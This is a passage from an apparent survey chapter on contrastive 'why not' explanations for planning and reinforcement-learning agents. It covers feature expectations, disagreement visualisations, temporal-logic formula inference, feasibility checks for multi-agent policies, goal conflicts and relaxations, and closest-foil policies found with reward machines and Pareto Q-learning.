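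A good answer would include both comparisons: "Your path would have found the target sooner this time, but I didn't know where it was, and my search finds it at least twice as often." A robot that reported only the expected values would seem to deny what the user can see, and one that reported only the scores from this run would wrongly concede that it had made a bad decision.

The difference in value, 215.6, also overstates how much value is lost by visiting the cell of interest first. The user's path is fixed in advance, so it cannot change in response to sensor readings. A robot that visited the cell first and then searched with its sensor would do at least as well as the user's path, and probably much better. The optimal foil would include this adaptive search. Kraske and colleagues recognise that people adjust their plans when they learn something new, and that treating the user's suggestion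 as a fixed path is a substantial assumption.

In Kraske and colleagues' second example, the user proposes a path to a cell that the robot cannot reach with its limited battery. The system shortens the path and compares it with the optimal policy, which again does better on the target, with a feature expectation of 0.550 against 0.241. But the shortened path never reaches the cell the user asked about, so it is not a foil for the question. The informative part of the answer is that the battery makes the request impossible, and the sample explanation begins with this.

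Computing feature expectations requires a model of the environment or a record of what the agent expected. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that this information cannot in general be recovered afterwards from an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the total future reward for each action in each state. Suppose two actions lead to different places, and the agent can then earn a reward of 2 from either. Both actions have a Q-value of 2, so the Q-values don't show which place the agent expects to visit.

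The method records the agent's expected future states during training. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it makes a matching update to a table of how often it expects to visit each state and take each action there. Multiplying the entries by their rewards and adding the results gives back the Q-value. This is guaranteed to be exact for agents that store their values in tables starting at zero, but not for agents that use neural networks.

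The table describes what the agent learned to expect, which may be wrong. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack player on a small, fixed set of experiences, and it overestimated the risk that another card would take it over 21, so it stopped taking cards too early. For this player, a comparison of expected outcomes would accurately explain the decision to stop and show that it rested on a mistake.

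### Showing where two behaviours diverge

A system can show the difference instead of describing it. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that compares two trained agents. One agent acts while the algorithm checks what the other would do in each state. When their choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the algorithm records where it ends up. The simulation then returns to the point of disagreement, and the first agent continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the agent in control determines which situations come up.

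This can produce far more disagreements than anyone would want to watch, so the algorithm ranks them and shows five. It compares the states the agents reach after a fixed number of steps, rather than how strongly they disagree about the next action, because they may overtake a car on different sides and end up in the same place. Both agents rate each final state on a common scale. The algorithm adds the two ratings for each state and ranks a disagreement higher the further apart the totals are.

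This ranking can miss disagreements that come from different objectives. Suppose one agent rates state A at 1 and state B at 0, while the other gives them the opposite ratings. Each state's two ratings add up to 1, so the difference between the states' totals is 0, and the algorithm treats the disagreement as unimportant even though the agents have opposite preferences. The problem does not arise when a single agent compares its own policy with a foil, because it can rate both final states by its own objective.

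*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) adapts the method to a single agent. Its system, COViz, makes a simulated car take its second-best action and then lets it drive normally. The video shows this alternative car in red alongside the original for seven steps. The difference may not be visible in fewer steps, and later events increasingly affect what the viewer sees if the video runs longer.

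As in the work of Sukkerd and colleagues, the system chooses the foil, though its designers note that a user could choose the action instead. The chosen action affects only one step. If the user asks why the car didn't stay in the right-hand lane and the system forces it to move there, the car may immediately move back. To show what would have happened if the car had stayed there, the system would need a policy that satisfies G *rightLane*, not just a different first action.

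Viewers can see where the behaviours diverge and what happens next without understanding probabilities or formulas. But they have to guess why the agent preferred one outcome. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that COViz does not explicitly answer the "why" question, so they combine it with reward decomposition. For each action, reward decomposition shows a bar for each type of reward the car expects, such as rewards for speed, for changing lanes and for driving in the right-hand lane. The bars play the same role as the named qualities in the building example.

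The combination also puts two different comparisons on the same screen. The bars show what the agent expects on average, while the video shows what happened in one simulation. If another car brakes unexpectedly in the video, the rejected action may look better or worse than the bars suggest. An interface could reduce this confusion by showing several simulations or by labelling the video as one possible outcome.

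The choice of clips can also mislead viewers. In one of Amitai and Amir's highway summaries, an agent trained to keep its distance from the car in front happened to be in an empty lane. It drove faster than the other agent and looked less careful, although it was following its objective.

### Finding a formula that separates two sets of behaviours

A set of examples may have a pattern that a short statement can capture. Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, start with two sets of plans and look for an LTL formula that is true of the plans in one set and false of those in the other. They measure its accuracy as the proportion of plans that it classifies correctly:

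accuracy = (plans in the first set that satisfy the formula + plans in the second set that violate it) ÷ all plans.

The search uses a few templates, such as "p is always true", "p eventually happens" and "if p happens, q happened earlier". A formula can join several statements made from the same template. With ten propositions, a template that relates two of them gives 100 possible statements and 2¹⁰⁰ ways to combine them, far too many to test one by one.

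The program, BayesLTL, uses probabilities to guide its search. Before processing the plans, it gives formulas with more statements lower probabilities, which favours short explanations. The designer can also give higher probabilities to particular templates or propositions. Earlier methods looked for the shortest formula that classified every plan correctly, so a single faulty recording could prevent them from finding one. BayesLTL accepts formulas that classify nearly all plans correctly, and it can return several.

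To answer a why-not question, an agent could compare a set of its own good plans with a set of plans that satisfy the user's request. However, the request itself separates the two sets perfectly. If the user asks why the shopping robot didn't leave with everything, the agent might reply that the robot leaves with everything in one set of plans and not in the other. To avoid this, the agent would have to exclude the request φ, and anything equivalent to it, from its search for a difference.

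Suppose the robot can afford only one item, and all the plans in its own set are honest. "Never leave with an unpaid item" then separates the two sets of plans and is an excellent explanation. But "never hold both items at once" may separate them just as well, although the robot has no rule against holding both, and the two formulas would then score equally on accuracy. The user learns a reliable difference between the sets, but not whether it affected the agent's choice. If the agent's objective is known, one can check this by testing whether the formula corresponds to one of the agent's rules or costs.

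The result also depends on which plans are in the sets. With one fact and one foil, almost any difference would separate them, including the number of steps. Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, criticise this kind of method because the inferred formula depends strongly on how the examples were generated. They work from the agent's policy instead. For each candidate formula, they train a new policy to satisfy it, then measure how closely its choice of actions matches the original policy's. This summarises what the agent seems to be trying to do, but does not compare its behaviour with an alternative the user has named.

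When outcomes depend on chance, the same policy may satisfy a formula in one run and violate it in the next. In the search example, both behaviours sometimes find the target and sometimes don't, so "eventually find the target" cannot separate them. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) infer formulas that include probabilities, and they compare models of the systems' random behaviour instead of individual runs. "Find the target with probability at least 0.5" would separate the robot's policy from the user's path, regardless of the outcome of any single run.

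## Explaining why no behaviour satisfies the question

A comparison needs a foil, and some questions don't have one. When the user asks why the shopping robot didn't buy everything, Kasenberg and colleagues' system stores only the type of answer, without a foil or evidence, so the robot can say only that buying everything was impossible.

A fuller answer would include where the attempt fails and which condition is missing. Here it fails at the second purchase, because the robot can't afford one item after buying the other. The user may also want to know which requirements conflict. In this case, the robot could buy either the glasses or the watch, but not both. The user needs to know about the shortage if they could give the robot more money, and about the conflict if they have to shorten the shopping list.

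An agent that knows how its environment works could find the failing step and the missing condition with little extra effort. The automaton for φ records progress, so a search of the product MDP shows that the robot can reach a state where it has bought one item, but none where it has bought both. The robot could then check what the remaining purchase requires and find that *canAfford* is false. A trained policy doesn't include a list of what each action requires, so anyone explaining it has to infer the requirements from its behaviour.

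### Checking what a trained team does

Boggess and colleagues designed their method for teams of this kind. In their rescue example, robots II and III put out the fire, robots I and II clear the obstacle, and robots I and III rescue the victim. Suppose the user instead proposes that robots I and II clear the obstacle, robot I rescue the victim alone, and robots II and III put out the fire last.

The system first builds a small model of what the team does by running the policy and recording only which robots have completed which tasks. With three robots and three tasks, each state of the model has nine yes-or-no entries, all "no" at the start. When robots II and III complete the fire task, their entries for it change to "yes". The system recognises a completed task by the reward the robots receive for it, and estimates the probability of each transition from how often it occurred.

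The verification program Prism then searches the model for a path that completes the user's tasks in the requested order. The system classifies the request as feasible if the probability of such a path is above zero.

If Prism finds no such path, the recorded runs may have missed it, so the system runs the policy again. To choose where to start, it scores each path by how many of the requested tasks the robots have completed in order, and it abandons a path as soon as it breaks the request. For example, suppose the user wants robots II and III to put out the fire and then robot II to clear the obstacle alone. The state after robots II and III put out the fire scores 1. If robots I and II then clear the obstacle together, the score drops to minus infinity. New runs start from the states with the highest scores, and the system breaks ties by choosing the states with the fewest samples. It then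 adds the results to the model and checks the request again.

If the request still fails, the system looks for the first task it cannot get past. In the user's plan this is the obstacle, because the team always starts with the fire. The system takes the states in which the robots have cleared the obstacle and compares them with the rest, using the Quine–McCluskey algorithm. This standard method finds a short logical formula that is true of one set of cases and false of another. If several combinations of conditions would do, the system chooses the one closest to the user's request. Here there is only one:

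*fire-II* ∧ *fire-III* ∧ *obstacle-I* ∧ *obstacle-II*

Robot II took part in both tasks, and a robot can complete only one task per step, so the fire must have come first. The system reports this as the reason, changes the request to match, and checks it again.

| Request | Task that fails | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| obstacle (I, II), victim (I), fire (II, III) | obstacle | The robots must put out the fire first |
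| fire (II, III), obstacle (I, II), victim (I) | victim | Robot I needs robot III's help |
| fire (II, III), obstacle (I, II), victim (I, III) | none | |

After two repairs, the request is the same as the robots' original plan. The user has learned two reasons why the proposal failed, but not whether a smaller change would have kept part of it. The system makes the smallest change it can at each failure, which doesn't guarantee the smallest change overall. If no recorded run completes a task, the system has nothing to compare, so it reports this and removes the task from the request.

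Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four simulated domains, with one feasible and one infeasible request for each team. The table gives the times for the smallest and largest team in each domain.

| Domain | Agents | Feasible request | Infeasible request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 0.8 s | 2.2 s |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
| Collecting food | 3 | 0.9 s | 2.9 s |
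| Collecting food | 5 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Warehouse | 2 | 0.8 s | 15.5 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
| Doors held open by pressure plates | 5 | 0.8 s | 3.0 s |
| Doors held open by pressure plates | 9 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

Infeasible requests take longer because they need the extra runs and the explanation. The larger tests also had three failures to explain instead of one, so the number of agents accounts for only part of the increase. Two minutes is a long wait in a conversation, but acceptable for someone reviewing a plan in advance.

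The method is this fast only because trained teams are repetitive. Nine agents and five tasks give 45 yes-or-no entries, which can combine in about 35 trillion ways, but the model of the nine-agent team contained just 132 states.

### One policy or every policy

The method tests whether the *existing* policy could ever do what the user asked, while the planners in earlier sections test whether *any* policy could, so their answers can differ.

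The delivery robot can drive straight to its depot at a cost of 4 or go by the pharmacy at a cost of 8. Suppose it learned its route by trial and error and now always takes the direct road. When the user asks why it didn't go to the pharmacy first, a planner finds the pharmacy route and reports that it costs 4 more. A test of the existing policy finds no run that visits the pharmacy and returns "infeasible". Both results are correct, but a user who sees "infeasible" will probably conclude that the road to the pharmacy is closed.

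This happens with any policy that has only one trajectory, because every request that trajectory doesn't satisfy is infeasible. The test is more informative when chance produces a variety of team behaviours to compare.

The reasons have the same limitation as the verdict. "The robots must put out the fire first" may be true because the fire blocks the way to the obstacle, or it may describe a habit the team acquired in training, perhaps because the fire was closer. The recorded runs would look the same in both cases, so a more accurate wording would be "In every recorded run, the robots put out the fire first." Boggess and colleagues claim that their explanations are correct and complete, but their proof shows only that the repairs eventually end in a feasible request, not that the conditions found are causes.

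Limited sampling weakens the claim further. Boggess and colleagues used ten extra runs of at most 50 steps each. If the team does what the user asked in 1 per cent of runs from the same starting situations, all ten runs will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. It would take about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The runs already in the model help, but no number of runs can prove that a probability is exactly zero. Boggess and colleagues therefore say that a request is infeasible "with high probability", given enough runs of sufficient length, but they don't calculate that probability.

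A "yes" can be wrong too. The paper's states record which robots completed which tasks, but not in what order. Suppose that in one run the robots clear the obstacle, put out the fire and stop. In another they put out the fire, clear the obstacle and rescue the victim. If the same robots do the first two tasks in both runs, both pass through the same state, so the model contains a path that joins the start of the first run to the end of the second. On this path the robots clear the obstacle, put out the fire and rescue the victim, which the team may never do. The proof is wrong to treat a whole path as possible because each of its transitions has occurred. The system could avoid the mistake by storing the order of the tasks in each state, but this would make the model larger.

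Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, deal with another source of uncertainty. In their setting, each agent follows its own policy, sees only part of the environment and shares no clock with the others, so the records may not show which of two tasks came first. Suppose agents 2 and 4 complete task C together while agent 1 completes task B elsewhere. If the user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete C when only task A is complete, the system replies that B *may* need to be complete as well.

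To avoid overlooking a requirement, the system treats B as if it came before C, then uses "may" in the answer to mark B as uncertain. This is more honest than saying "must". The method handled up to 19 tasks and 9 agents. But "may" covers only doubt about the order of recorded events. A condition stated without "may" could still be something these particular policies happen to do, rather than a requirement.

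### Missing preconditions

Testing what the environment allows can separate a habit from a real requirement. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) does this with a simulator. The user proposes a complete plan, and the system runs it. If an action fails, the system looks for a precondition that was missing at that moment.

Their main example comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must jump over a rolling skull to reach a key. The user asks why the agent didn't just walk left, and the simulator shows that this fails. But the simulator's state is a block of computer memory, which would mean nothing to the user, so the system uses a vocabulary of concepts such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". Each concept has a classifier, a small program trained on examples to recognise whether the concept is true in a given state.

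Any concept that is false when the action fails could be the missing precondition. Suppose walking left fails when three concepts are false: "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". The system takes random walks from states in the two plans and tries walking left in the states it reaches. If this works when the player has no key, the system rules out "holding the key". It rules out "on a ladder" if walking left works when the player isn't on one. "No skull on the left" remains because it is true every time the action works.

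If the system rules out every concept, it reports that the vocabulary is too small to explain the failure. This is useful because the user or a domain expert can then add concepts.

A concept may also survive by coincidence, so the system estimates how likely it is to be a real precondition. Suppose the classifiers make no mistakes. If a concept is true in half of all states, each successful action in a state where it is true doubles the odds that it is a precondition. If it is true in 99 per cent of states, each success raises the odds by only about 1 per cent, because the concept would probably have been true anyway.

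Sreedharan and colleagues' system found the right precondition for all four failed plans from the game, but in one case its confidence was only 0.511. That precondition was a very common concept, and it ranked first because about 100 samples had eliminated all the others. A confidence threshold of 0.6 would have suppressed this correct explanation. The researchers also chose the game's concepts themselves, expecting them to be relevant, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would supply the right vocabulary.

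The simulator can show that an action fails whatever policy the agent follows. But the explanation concerns only the plan the user proposed, and another plan with the same property might work. In the warehouse, a missing precondition would explain why Tom couldn't load pallet 2 at the moment he set up shelf 6, but the user would be wrong to conclude that he can never load it.

The system also stops at the first failure. For the user's rescue plan, it would explain that the fire comes before the obstacle but leave out robot I's need for help. This omission put an adapted version of the method at a disadvantage in Boggess and colleagues' user study.

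### Points that every plan must pass

When no plan satisfies the request, the explanation should identify a step at which every attempt fails. In planning research, a landmark is a condition that every valid plan must make true at some point. But an impossible problem has no valid plans from which to extract landmarks.

*Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) avoids this problem by simplifying the model until a plan exists and extracting landmarks from the simpler model. The simplification only removes restrictions, so any plan that worked in the full model would also work in the simpler one and would have to pass the same landmarks. The system can therefore treat the landmarks as subgoals and look for one that cannot be reached in the full model.

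In the shop, for example, one could remove money from the model. The robot can then buy everything, and every plan for doing so reaches a state with one item bought before a state with both bought. With money restored, the robot can still reach the first state but not the second. The failure is therefore at the second purchase, and the missing condition is enough money, because no plan existed until that restriction was removed.

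*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) extends the idea to systems that combine separate actions with continuous change. Its explanation is a smaller planning problem with the same starting point but an earlier goal that every valid plan would have to reach. Suppose a robot's battery would run out before it reached a corridor door, and someone asks why it didn't inspect the room at the end of the corridor. "I couldn't have reached the door" is easier to check than "I couldn't have inspected the room", and it rules out every other task beyond the door. The paper's definition of a planning problem includes a depth limit, so the explanation doesn't rule out plans beyond that limit.

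### Requirements that conflict

Often each requirement can be met on its own, but not all of them together. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, search directly for such combinations. They object to comparing a plan with a single alternative, because the two may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the question. The warehouse foil in which Jerry sets up a shelf that nobody uses is an example. They instead report what *all* plans with the requested property have in common.

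In their example, a truck with 13 units of fuel has three packages to deliver to different places. It has enough fuel to deliver any two, but not all three. The three deliveries form a minimal unsolvable goal subset, which is a set of goals that no single plan can achieve, although each smaller subset has a plan that achieves it. If the user asks why the truck doesn't deliver package 0, the answer is that it would then have to leave package 1 or package 2 undelivered. With 16 units of fuel, it could deliver all three.

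The simplest way to find every conflict is to call a planner for each selection of goals, but ten goals have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections. In the follow-up *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues explore the reachable states once and test the selections against the result. They also allow properties written in LTLf, so the requested property φ can be one of the goals.

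Their example has two trucks with limited fuel and five properties that a user might want:

1. Truck 1 uses the road between L0 and L4.
2. Truck 0 avoids the road between L0 and L1.
3. Truck 1 avoids the road between L1 and L2.
4. Package 1 goes onto a truck only once.
5. Package 1 arrives before package 2.

The conflicts are {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. Property 5 appears only in the last. If the user asks why package 1 doesn't arrive before package 2, the answer is that either package 1 would have to go onto a truck more than once or truck 1 would have to use the road between L1 and L2.

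The user still has to decide what to give up, and minimal correction sets can help. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), in which a language model mediates between the user and the planner, defines a minimal correction set as a set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable together, with no goal removed unnecessarily. These sets can be worked out from the conflicts, because each must contain at least one goal from every conflict.

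In the truck example, the minimal correction sets are {3}, {2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. A user who wants all five properties can therefore keep four by letting truck 1 use the road between L1 and L2. Loading package 1 twice would resolve the conflict over the order of delivery but leave the conflict {2, 3} unresolved. Few users would see this from the list of conflicts alone, so an agent should offer both the conflicts and the correction sets.

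Users who add constraints one after another may not want to see every conflict. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) shows only the conflicts that involve a constraint added in the latest round. If the previous round had a solution, this omits no conflicts, because every conflict must involve a new constraint. If the previous round was already impossible, the filter hides the old conflicts, and resolving the displayed ones won't be enough to produce a plan.

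The follow-up's fastest method for these tests handled about four or five temporal properties at a time, though results varied widely between domains. With a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, it solved four delivery problems with one property but none with six. In a purchasing domain, it solved eight problems with ten properties.

When φ is impossible by itself, the conflict consists of φ alone, and reporting it adds nothing to "That was impossible." The agent can sometimes give a more informative explanation by splitting the request. If "buy everything" becomes two goals, buying the glasses and buying the watch, the conflict shows that the robot could have bought either item but not both.

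### Changes that would make the request possible

Even then, the shopping robot's explanation does not mention money. Eifler and colleagues' follow-up left open why a conflict exists. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann answer this in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* by searching for a minimal relaxation, the smallest loosening of the plan's resource limits and time windows that removes the conflict. For example, the agent might say that it could meet both goals if a deadline were an hour later.

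For the truck, the relaxation would be a little more fuel, above 13 units and no more than 16. For the shopping robot, it would be the extra money it needs to buy both items. The user can then see what to change, if they control the limit. When several limits could be relaxed, there may be several minimal relaxations, and a later deadline may be much easier to arrange than a larger fuel tank. The agent may still not choose the requested behaviour once it is possible, so finding a change that would make the agent prefer it is a separate problem.

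### When success depends on the environment

Kasenberg and colleagues also cite Raman and colleagues (2013), who explain why robots with temporal-logic specifications cannot complete their tasks. Such a specification may be impossible to satisfy in any circumstances, as when a robot must visit the kitchen and must also never enter it. The conflict between the two rules then fully explains why the robot cannot complete its task.

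A robot that has to react to events can also fail because of what happens around it. Suppose it must visit the kitchen and must never open a closed door. It can't guarantee that it will obey both rules, because someone might close the kitchen door and leave it closed. A list of conflicting rules would be misleading, because the robot can obey both whenever the door is open. The explanation has to describe what could happen in the environment, for example, "If someone closes the kitchen door, I can't get in without breaking a rule."

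Whether a request counts as impossible therefore depends on how reliably the user wants the agent to succeed. Suppose the delivery robot has to collect medicine from a pharmacy that is sometimes closed. The request would count as feasible under Boggess and colleagues' test if the robot's policy ever succeeded, but a user who needs the medicine tonight may want a guarantee. The robot should tell that user that the pharmacy may be closed, then offer the route with the best chance of success.

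## Finding alternatives when the agent's objective is unknown

An agent can find the best behaviour that satisfies φ only if it has an objective for ranking behaviours. A trained policy may come without one, because whoever trained it lost the reward function or kept it private. The policy then gives an action for every state but no way to score the alternatives. If the delivery robot followed such a policy, an observer could watch it drive straight to the depot every day without learning that the detour by the pharmacy costs 8 instead of 4.

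Lequen and colleagues use closeness to the original policy in place of the missing objective, so their foil satisfies φ while departing as little as possible from what the agent normally does. If the policy's choices reflect whatever its training rewarded, a foil that changes few of them should still serve most of the original purpose.

### Measuring closeness

The distance between two policies is the number of states in which they choose different actions:

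d(π₁, π₂) = |{s ∈ S : π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)}|.

The closest foil is the policy satisfying φ with the smallest distance from the original. When a user states several preferences, the method looks for a closest policy for each combination of them. If one policy satisfies only some of the preferences that another satisfies, the method keeps the first in the answer only if it is closer to the original.

The method needs a complete policy, not just a record of the robot's usual trip. Once the robot has turned off towards the pharmacy, it has to get from there to the depot, so it needs an action to take at the pharmacy. A complete policy specifies one even if the robot never normally goes there.

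The formal definition is too strict because it requires the foil to satisfy φ from every state. No policy can satisfy G *safe* from a square beside a cliff, since the agent has broken the rule before it moves. The experiments avoid this problem by starting every run from a fixed position.

### Turning closeness into rewards

To find such policies by trial and error, the method converts the formulas and the original policy into reward machines, automata that pay out reward according to what has happened so far. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed these machines in 2018 and refined the definition in *Reward Machines* (2020). Lequen and colleagues use three kinds:

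- The machine for a co-safe formula pays 1 when the agent first satisfies the formula, and 0 at every other step.
- The machine for a safe formula pays −1 when the agent first violates the formula, and 0 at every other step.
- The machine for the original policy pays +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the original would have taken, and −c whenever it takes another.

For example, the rule "if you are beside a cliff, step away immediately" needs a machine with three states. It starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 when the agent enters an unsafe square. If the next square is safe, it returns to state 0. If the next square is also unsafe, it gives a reward of −1 and moves to state 2, where it stays. The machine for the original policy has only one state, because whether the agent's action matches that policy at one step doesn't depend on earlier steps.

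Lequen and colleagues set c to 5. The penalty has to be fairly large because an agent has more chances to earn +1 on a longer trip. Suppose the original policy reaches its goal in 6 steps and, ignoring discounting, earns 6. If an agent first steps away from the goal, it then has 7 steps left under the original policy, so it earns 7 − c. This detour would score higher for agreement than the original policy if c were 0, but it scores 2 when c is 5.

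### The Pareto front

Each policy now has a separate score for each reward machine. With one preference, to collect a treasure, the options might be these:

| Policy | Departures | Steps in agreement | Agreement score | Treasure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Short detour to the treasure | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Long detour to the treasure | 2 | 8 | −2 | 1 |
| Detour that misses the treasure | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

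One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The short detour dominates both the detour that misses the treasure and the long detour, which collects the same treasure with less agreement. The original policy and the short detour are each better on one objective, so neither dominates the other. These two policies form the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

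The usual shortcut is to find the policy that maximises a weighted sum of the scores. In this example, the original policy maximises the sum if the treasure is worth less than 4 points of agreement, and the short detour does if the treasure is worth more. Lequen and colleagues reject this approach because users exploring alternatives may not know how to weight their preferences.

A weighted sum can also miss part of the front. Suppose there were a second treasure, and a longer trip scored 0 for agreement and 2 for treasure. The short detour would still be on the front, but no weight would select it. It would score as high as the original only if each treasure were worth at least 4, and as high as the longer trip only if each were worth at most 2.

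To find the whole front in one training run, Lequen and colleagues adapt Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) introduced in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action in each state. Pareto Q-learning stores a set of score vectors, one for each trade-off that is still available after the action. Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it updates a set:

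1. Collect the vectors for every action available in the next state.
2. Remove the dominated ones.
3. Multiply the rest by the discount factor and add the average immediate reward.

Suppose the agent takes one step along the original path, which earns (1, 0), and its options from there are worth (5, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The algorithm removes the last option because (1, 1) dominates it. Without discounting, adding the step's reward to the other two gives {(6, 0), (2, 1)}, the values of the two policies on the front.

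Both policies pass through the same state and then act differently, so the agent must remember which trade-off it is pursuing. It must also track the state of every reward machine, much as a planner does in a product MDP. In a companion paper, *Pareto Q-Learning with Reward Machines* (2026), Lequen and colleagues report that an algorithm that uses the machines' structure learns faster than plain Pareto Q-learning on the product MDP.

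Finding a whole front is still more work than finding one policy, and *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason designers usually settle for a weighted sum. The front can also grow quickly, because each extra preference doubles the number of combinations a user might have to compare.

### Cliffs and dirty tables

Lequen and colleagues tested the method in two simulated grid worlds. In the first, an agent crosses a map from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right without falling off a cliff. The four maps have 54 to 130 states, and each training run took 20,000 steps. In the second, a waiter serves and clears two tables. This world has 576 states, and training took 40,000 steps. Every run finished within two minutes on a laptop processor.

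| Test | What the user wanted | Policies found, including the original |
|---|---|---|
| Cliffs 1 | Collect the treasure | 2 |
| Cliffs 2 | Collect the treasure; stay away from cliff edges | 4 |
| Cliffs 3 | The same, with the treasure beside a cliff | 3 |
| Cliffs 4 | Approach an edge once and step away; never stay beside one for two steps | 3 |
| Restaurant 1 | Never leave both tables dirty at once | 2 |
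| Restaurant 2 | Serve the left table first | 2 |

On the first map, the treasure lies on the other side of the cliffs from the original route. The agent can collect it with a single departure from the original policy, because that policy contains a shortest path from every square and leads the agent past the treasure when the agent is on that side.

The second and third maps have the same two preferences, collecting the treasure and staying safe. On the second, the method found a policy for each preference and one that satisfied both, which differed most from the original policy. On the third, the agent can reach the treasure only by going near a cliff, so no policy can satisfy both preferences. The method returned three policies: the original, one that collects the treasure, and one that stays safe. A user who wanted both can see from this list that they have to choose. This is useful even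 if nobody knows the agent's objective, because the conflict comes from the map.

However, the list does not prove that the preferences conflict, because Pareto Q-learning learns from sampled experience and could miss a policy in a larger world.

On the fourth map, the method found no separate policy for the second preference alone, because the policy that satisfied both preferences dominated any that satisfied only the second.

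Lequen and colleagues compared the method with ordinary Q-learning, which they trained from scratch with rewards for the user's preferences. Their method converged in fewer steps on three of the maps. On the map with the unsafe treasure, Q-learning took longer when it received rewards for both preferences, because it kept switching between them before settling on one. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the original policy gives it feedback at every step, whereas Q-learning had to find the route by exploring. Q-learning also had no memory, so the researchers had to extend its state with a record of whether the agent had visited the treasure.

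In the restaurant, tables become dirty five steps after the waiter serves them. The original policy takes 27 steps. It serves the right table, then the left, and waits until both are dirty before clearing them. When the user asked for the tables never to be dirty at the same time, the method found a 25-step policy that clears the right table before serving the left.

If the waiter's objective had been to finish quickly, an exact planner would have chosen the faster behaviour. Here the foil can be better than the fact because the method selects the foil for its closeness to the fact. Lequen and colleagues acknowledge that the original policy is inefficient, so the answer to "Why did you leave both tables dirty?" may be that the waiter had no good reason.

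The method could not give this answer by itself, because none of its scores measures how long the job takes. The agreement score slightly penalises finishing early, since each extra step in agreement earns another point. The researchers could recognise the saving because they knew what the waiter was supposed to do.

All six tests are small, and Lequen and colleagues treat both worlds as deterministic. The restaurant does not strictly fit their definition, because its states as described leave out the five-step countdown, so the same action in the same state can lead to a dirty table on one occasion and not on another. The original policies also follow simple rules, such as taking the shortest path and going right when two routes are equally short. A policy learned by trial and error may be much less regular, particularly in states the agent seldom visits. Nobody other than the researchers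 judged whether the alternatives helped explain the agent.

### What the closest foil explains

The system can summarise a foil by listing the steps at which the agent incurred the penalty −c. For the treasure, the summary might be "I would have gone down here instead of right, and then carried on as usual." This answers "What would you have done differently?" well, but it doesn't answer "Why didn't you?" because it gives no reason to prefer the original plan.

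The number of departures from the policy is a poor guide to the cost of a request. If the delivery robot turns towards the pharmacy and then follows its policy to the depot, it departs from the policy once, whether the detour has a cost of 8 or 80. A user might take a single departure to mean that the robot could easily have granted the request.

The closest foil may also be needlessly bad. If the robot rarely visited the pharmacy in training, its policy there may be to take the slow road to the depot. The closest foil then takes the slow road too, because switching to the fast one would be a second departure from the policy, and the trip costs 12 instead of 8. Closeness protects against such mistakes only if the original policy makes good choices wherever the foil leads. Lequen and colleagues recognise that they depend on this.

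The training rewards also measure closeness differently from the formal distance. The distance counts every state in which the policies differ, including states the agent never reaches, while the rewards depend only on the steps the agent takes. A policy that differs from the original in 50 unvisited states has a distance of 50 but earns a perfect agreement score. If the agent passes through one changed state three times, the distance counts one difference, but the agent receives the penalty three times.

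Discounting adds another discrepancy. An agent that departs at the first step loses 6 points, the 5-point penalty plus the point it would have earned for agreeing. With the discount factor of 0.95 used on the cliff maps, a departure at step 20 reduces its return by only 6 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 2.3 points. A trip with departures at steps 20 and 21 would therefore score higher in training than an equally long trip with a single departure at the start.

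The same applies to the formulas. Breaking a safe formula at step 20 carries a penalty of about 0.38 instead of 1, so a policy can improve its score by breaking the user's rule later. The user probably didn't have in mind a trade-off between agreement and *when* the agent breaks a rule. None of the reported policies did this, but the definition of the front allows policies that do.

Lequen and colleagues describe the agreement reward as a proxy and suggest replacing it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. An agent could then compute a foil that is optimal for the inferred objective. But different objectives can produce the same behaviour. The robot's daily trip along the direct road fits any set of costs that gives the pharmacy route a higher total cost, so it shows that the detour has a higher cost but not how much higher. The agent would have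 to label any figure for the difference in its explanation as an estimate.

### Adjusting what the agent has learned

Sometimes the reward function or the agent's learned values are available. An earlier method from van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues' *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018) uses both. It also requires a model that predicts the results of actions, which can be learned.

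In their example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method builds a foil by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

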